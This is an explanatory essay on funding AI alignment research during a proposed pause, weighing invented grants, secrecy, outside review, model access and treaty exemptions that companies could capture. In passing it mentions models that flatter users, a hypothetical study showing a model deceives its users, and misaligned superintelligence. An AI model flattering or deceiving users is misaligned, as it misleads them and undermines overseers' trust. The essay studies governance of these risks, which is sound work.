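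Not all alignment researchers see their work as a substitute for a slowdown. In one survey, most supported slowing or pausing AI progress, and the most common response to the claim that their field was on track to finish before human-level AI was "somewhat disagree". Pause advocates could lose some well-informed allies if they told all alignment researchers to stop their work.

Stopping alignment research would also remove much of the reason for a halt. The MIRI writer who ranked alignment first in 2023 pointed out that a ten-year delay "doesn't solve anything" unless people use the time to work out alignment. In the worked example, a halt is valuable only because it raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%. If nobody did research during the halt, that gain would vanish and the halt would only be a postponement.

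The supporter of a moratorium partly answered this by saying that even ten years would be worth a great deal, because by the end people might understand the problem much better and might even learn that alignment is impossible. But finding that out would itself be alignment research. The MIRI writer, who had worked in the field for ten years, added that a decade can easily pass with very little intellectual progress.

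A permanent ban is one of two positions consistent with ending alignment research. If humanity never builds superintelligence, it never needs to align one, and PauseAI's proposal allows for this outcome if the problem proves unsolvable. Some supporters of a halt would be content to wait a century or forever. If the research ended, the ban would have to hold for as long as people could build superintelligence, because no technical solution would arrive to make it safe to lift.

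The other is to use the time for something else, such as making people smarter first, as Soares and Yudkowsky propose. Critics reply that uploading a human mind looks decades away. Some also doubt that it would be safe, since an uploaded person who thought much faster than everyone else might destroy humanity by accident. Even if the plan worked, it would only delay alignment research, which would still be needed.

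Elmore's view that meaningful safety work must wait until after a pause is easier to defend than a call to end that work for good, but it assumes that researchers will be ready when the pause begins. A supporter of mind uploading has argued that people in that field need to train beforehand if a pause may be short or fragile, whereas an indefinite pause would leave time to build the field from nothing. The same reasoning applies to alignment. A donor who expects a pause to last only a few years therefore has a reason to keep some alignment researchers employed now, even while giving most of the money to campaigning for a pause.

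## Where the conditions conflict, tested on four grants

A donor who tries to satisfy all four conditions will find that meeting one can mean breaking another. Four invented grants show where this happens:

- A mathematician at a nonprofit receives $250,000 to study how an AI system could be sure that a successor it builds will keep its goals. The nonprofit takes no money from AI companies, and her results stay inside it unless its director decides to release them.
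- A university team receives $600,000 to find out why openly available models flatter their users. It publishes papers and code as soon as they are ready.
- A government fund of $30 million, similar to The Alignment Project, pays outside researchers for theory and experiments. A frontier developer contributed a fifth of the money, but civil servants choose the projects.
- An alignment team inside a company that trains frontier models receives $2 million from a charity. It studies each new model before release and looks for training methods that will make the next one more honest.

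The verdicts below are inferences from what MIRI, PauseAI, PauseAI US and their staff have published. None of them has judged grants like these.

| Grant | Binding limits | Independence | Theory or existing models | Restraint in publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University team | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Government fund | No, but the government could change this | Partly | Depends on the projects | Depends on the grant terms |
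| Company team | No | No | No | Only towards outsiders |

Every grant fails the first condition because no government has imposed the kind of ceiling on training that MIRI and PauseAI want. Only the government behind the fund could do anything about that. The failure probably wouldn't rule the grants out, because Scher and colleagues list funding for safety research among the steps people could take today, before any treaty exists.

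The university team is only "mostly" independent because it may rent its chips from a cloud company that has invested in a developer. It fails the last condition because nobody checks its results for capabilities spillover before publication. A pause supporter who thinks interpretability rarely helps capabilities might not mind the lack of a check.

The verdict on the company team's restraint is the oddest, because its kind of secrecy does little to prevent capabilities spillover. The company may hide the team's methods from rivals, but its own engineers, who are about to train a larger model, can use them immediately.

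No organisation holds the conditions in all four columns equally firmly. Restraint in publishing comes almost entirely from MIRI, and independence mostly from PauseAI US. The PauseAI US talking points came from a conference on grassroots lobbying, according to its call for applications, *PauseCon US*, so they were meant for volunteers about to meet congressional staff, not for grantmakers.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to prefer the university team to the mathematician. They can show politicians a published paper about flattery, but not a theorem that the mathematician keeps private. A PauseAI Australia volunteer told a safety researcher in 2026 that the group's meetings with politicians could not work without technical research to point to.

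### Secrecy and outside checking

The mathematician meets more conditions than anyone else, but her work is also the hardest to check. After two years, her donor has to decide whether to renew the grant. Suppose the donor initially gave her a 30% chance of finding something useful, and her director now reports that the work is going well. Directors tend to believe in their own projects, so suppose they would report this 95% of the time if the work was useful and 70% of the time if it was not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance that the work is useful:

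(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.37

The donor has learned almost nothing from the report. If an outside expert who approves 90% of useful work and 20% of useless work had approved the results, the chance that the work is useful would have risen to 66%. The director may be completely sincere but is still biased towards the project, and the nonprofit's independence from AI companies doesn't remove that bias.

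Secrecy does more harm when a developer is paying. Suppose the government fund gives itself the power to withhold dangerous results, then withholds a study of its donor's newest model. The study may contain a method that would help others build more capable systems, or show that the donor's model deceives its users. Outsiders can't tell which, and the developer benefits either way. So a funder that is only partly independent probably shouldn't have the power to withhold results, even if a fully independent one should.

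The same problem arises inside the company, where managers can describe an embarrassing result as a dangerous one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel any contract term that stopped people from reporting treaty violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. An employee could then report a hidden training run, but probably not a study showing that a model flatters people.

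Closed review by outsiders is the obvious compromise, and the draft contains a version of it for AI models. Officials from the treaty's technical body would test models at its facilities or in monitored data centres, and could give member governments a summary of the results. The body's head could release the details if doing so might be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Inspectors who looked at a developer's training data would do so under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not take storage devices away.

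The mathematician's donor could do the same on a small scale by appointing a few confidential reviewers with no ties to her nonprofit or to any developer.

But each reviewer is another person who might leak the result. Suppose everyone who knows it has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If only the mathematician knows, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 10%. With five reviewers, six people know, and the chance is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. The 1% is a guess, but a result with many readers is unlikely to stay secret for the decades that a halt might last. Using fewer reviewers lowers the risk of a leak, but more people then have to take the result's quality on trust.

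Closed review also does nothing for the PauseAI volunteer, who still has no paper to show a politician.

### Independence and access to the newest models

The university team can study the internals of any model whose weights are public. But if a new closed model starts flattering users in a way that no earlier model did, only the company team can look inside it for the cause.

This loss matters most to a donor who wants to know how dangerous the newest systems are. Pause advocates have a strong interest in that question, since frightening test results help their case.

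A halt would stop the university team from falling further behind, since companies could no longer train larger models. But it wouldn't automatically give the team the models it lacks, because the draft by Scher and colleagues gives researchers no right to examine a company's models. The technical body could test models that companies trained, or trained further, under the treaty, but even member governments would need the owner's permission to access a model they had not trained. If a company kept running its best model from before the halt without training it further, that model might escape the tests. Negotiators could add a right of access, but companies would presumably resist it, since the weights would be worth even more once nobody could train a better model.

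Public computing resources would remove another form of dependence. If a government owned the chips, the university team would not have to rent them from a developer's business partner or use a developer's for free. This would be easier during a halt, because owners could keep their chips in monitored facilities and use them remotely, and the end of large training runs would leave a great deal of capacity idle. In the plan Scher and colleagues sketch for reaching their treaty, the United States, China and other countries also invest in shared research infrastructure.

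However, a public computer would mainly help researchers study open models, because it would not give them the weights of closed ones. A public institute with a legal right to inspect closed models would help more with those. One PauseAI organiser in Germany hopes people can shape the country's new AI security institute to be more useful for a pause than Britain's, though he did not explain how.

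At 2025 prices, $50 million would buy about 1,600 H100s for a public computer, enough to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. A government that built one for alignment researchers would therefore have to watch them as closely as it watched the companies. It would also have to decide whose projects counted as alignment.

### Exemptions for safety research during a halt

Some alignment experiments involve training new models. Suppose the company team has a method that seems to make small models more honest, and wants to know whether it works on large ones. The sensible test is to train two large models, one with the method and one without, but this also leaves the company with two new large models.

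Under the draft, the technical body could grant an exception for such a test, even above the ceiling. The more strictly governments enforced the halt, the more valuable an exception would become, because a company that obtained one would be the only company allowed to build something better. Every developer would then have a reason to describe its next model as a safety project.

Officials could reject the clumsier attempts. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* gives two deliberately obvious examples of "alignment" or "safety" work that seems flawed: Elon Musk's plan for an AI that "seeks truth", and attempts to stop models from discussing some politicised issue. The honesty experiment is much harder to judge, because the researchers may be sincere while their employer may want the exemption for the sake of the product.

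#### The argument about captured exemptions

In 2026, a commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post raised a broader version of this worry. The commenter was passing on an argument from a private group chat and warned that its members were generally hostile to stopping AI research.

In this argument, pause campaigners gather political support for a treaty but aren't very skilled political operators, so more skilled people take control of that support and use it for something else. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the American public from the railroads, but which the railroads may have ended up using to suppress competition.

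In the AI version, companies set up a sham body for industry self-regulation and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow. The panel forbids everyone else's research while the companies carry on with their own. Even if governments sign a treaty, the companies get an exception for "AI alignment research" under some reassuring name and keep working towards superintelligence relatively undisturbed.

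Another reader doubted that this would be worse than no regulation, since a few favoured companies would race less than companies in an open market. The commenter replied that it could make the AI companies more powerful or leave China as the sole leader. The reader thought both outcomes would still involve less racing, but conceded that they would make good regulation harder to achieve later.

The reader has a point if the main danger is the race, but one company with no rivals could still build a misaligned superintelligence, only more slowly. A captured exemption might also end public demand for a halt, because people would think they already had one. The commenter did not think any of this was a good enough reason to stop campaigning, which seems right, but it is a reason to care about the wording of the exemption.

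#### PauseAI's reply

PauseAI called the worry "valid and important" and argued that good design could largely prevent the problem. It wants a "tamper-evident" demand, clear enough for supporters to notice if somebody changes it, backed by careful drafting from policy groups. It would share power between its leadership and local groups, so that nobody could take over the movement by winning over a few leaders. It would also teach members to expect companies to claim they were already doing what the movement asked. PauseAI invited others to help examine how serious policy proposals could be subverted.

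A director of PauseAI Australia added that he had told representatives of other national chapters about a volunteer's idea for ethical investment guidelines that would account for catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could exploit the guidelines in the way the commenter described, and gave examples from greenwashing.

This is mildly encouraging evidence that experienced members would notice a sham. But PauseAI's reply is mostly about protecting the movement, and companies could capture a treaty panel without infiltrating PauseAI. PauseAI doesn't say in the reply who should sit on the panel or what should count as alignment research. It leaves drafting mainly to policy groups, so the best place to look for answers is a text such as MIRI's draft.

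#### Who would decide

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes some protection against capture. Governments would pay for the treaty's organisations, so a company could not threaten to withdraw their funding. The United States and China could each veto an exemption and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

The veto is probably the best of these safeguards. If an American company asked to train a large model and said it was for safety, China would have good reason to doubt the claim. But the veto would fail if both governments wanted exemptions for their own companies, since each could approve the other's. The wording also seems to let an exemption stand unless somebody vetoes it, whereas an ordinary medium-sized training run needs written approval from both countries' inspectors. Requiring both countries to approve exemptions in writing as well would be safer.

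Each government would send a representative to the division that classifies research, and the draft has no rule against sending a developer's employee. Negotiators could easily add a ban on people who work for a developer, own shares in one or have recently left one.

Finding enough other people would be harder. Scher and colleagues think that probably hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier AI. They cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. Most of these people presumably work for developers or used to, so they might be judging their friends if they sat on the panel, but without them the panel might not notice that a "safety" experiment was really a product. The panel could call them as expert witnesses without giving them a vote, but it would still rely heavily on what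 applicants chose to tell it, and some of its members might hope to work for those applicants later.

Removing the reward might therefore work better than perfecting the panel. Governments could require that any model trained under an exemption stay in a public facility and that officials delete it when the experiment ends. The company that trained the model could not sell it or use it to build another. A sincere alignment team would lose very little, but a company that wanted a product would have much less reason to apply. Its engineers would still remember what they had learned about training large models, which might be valuable if the halt ended.

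Governments could also refuse all exemptions above the ceiling. Companies would then have no exemption to exploit, and inspectors would not have to judge anyone's motives. But researchers could not test their methods on the more advanced systems that MIRI expects to pose the hardest problems.

A refusal would also leave the company's alignment team with less to do. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for helping people in this position, the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. A similar programme could move the alignment team to a public institute to study existing models without answering to a developer. The team would then meet most of the conditions it now fails, but the company would still own the models the team knows best.
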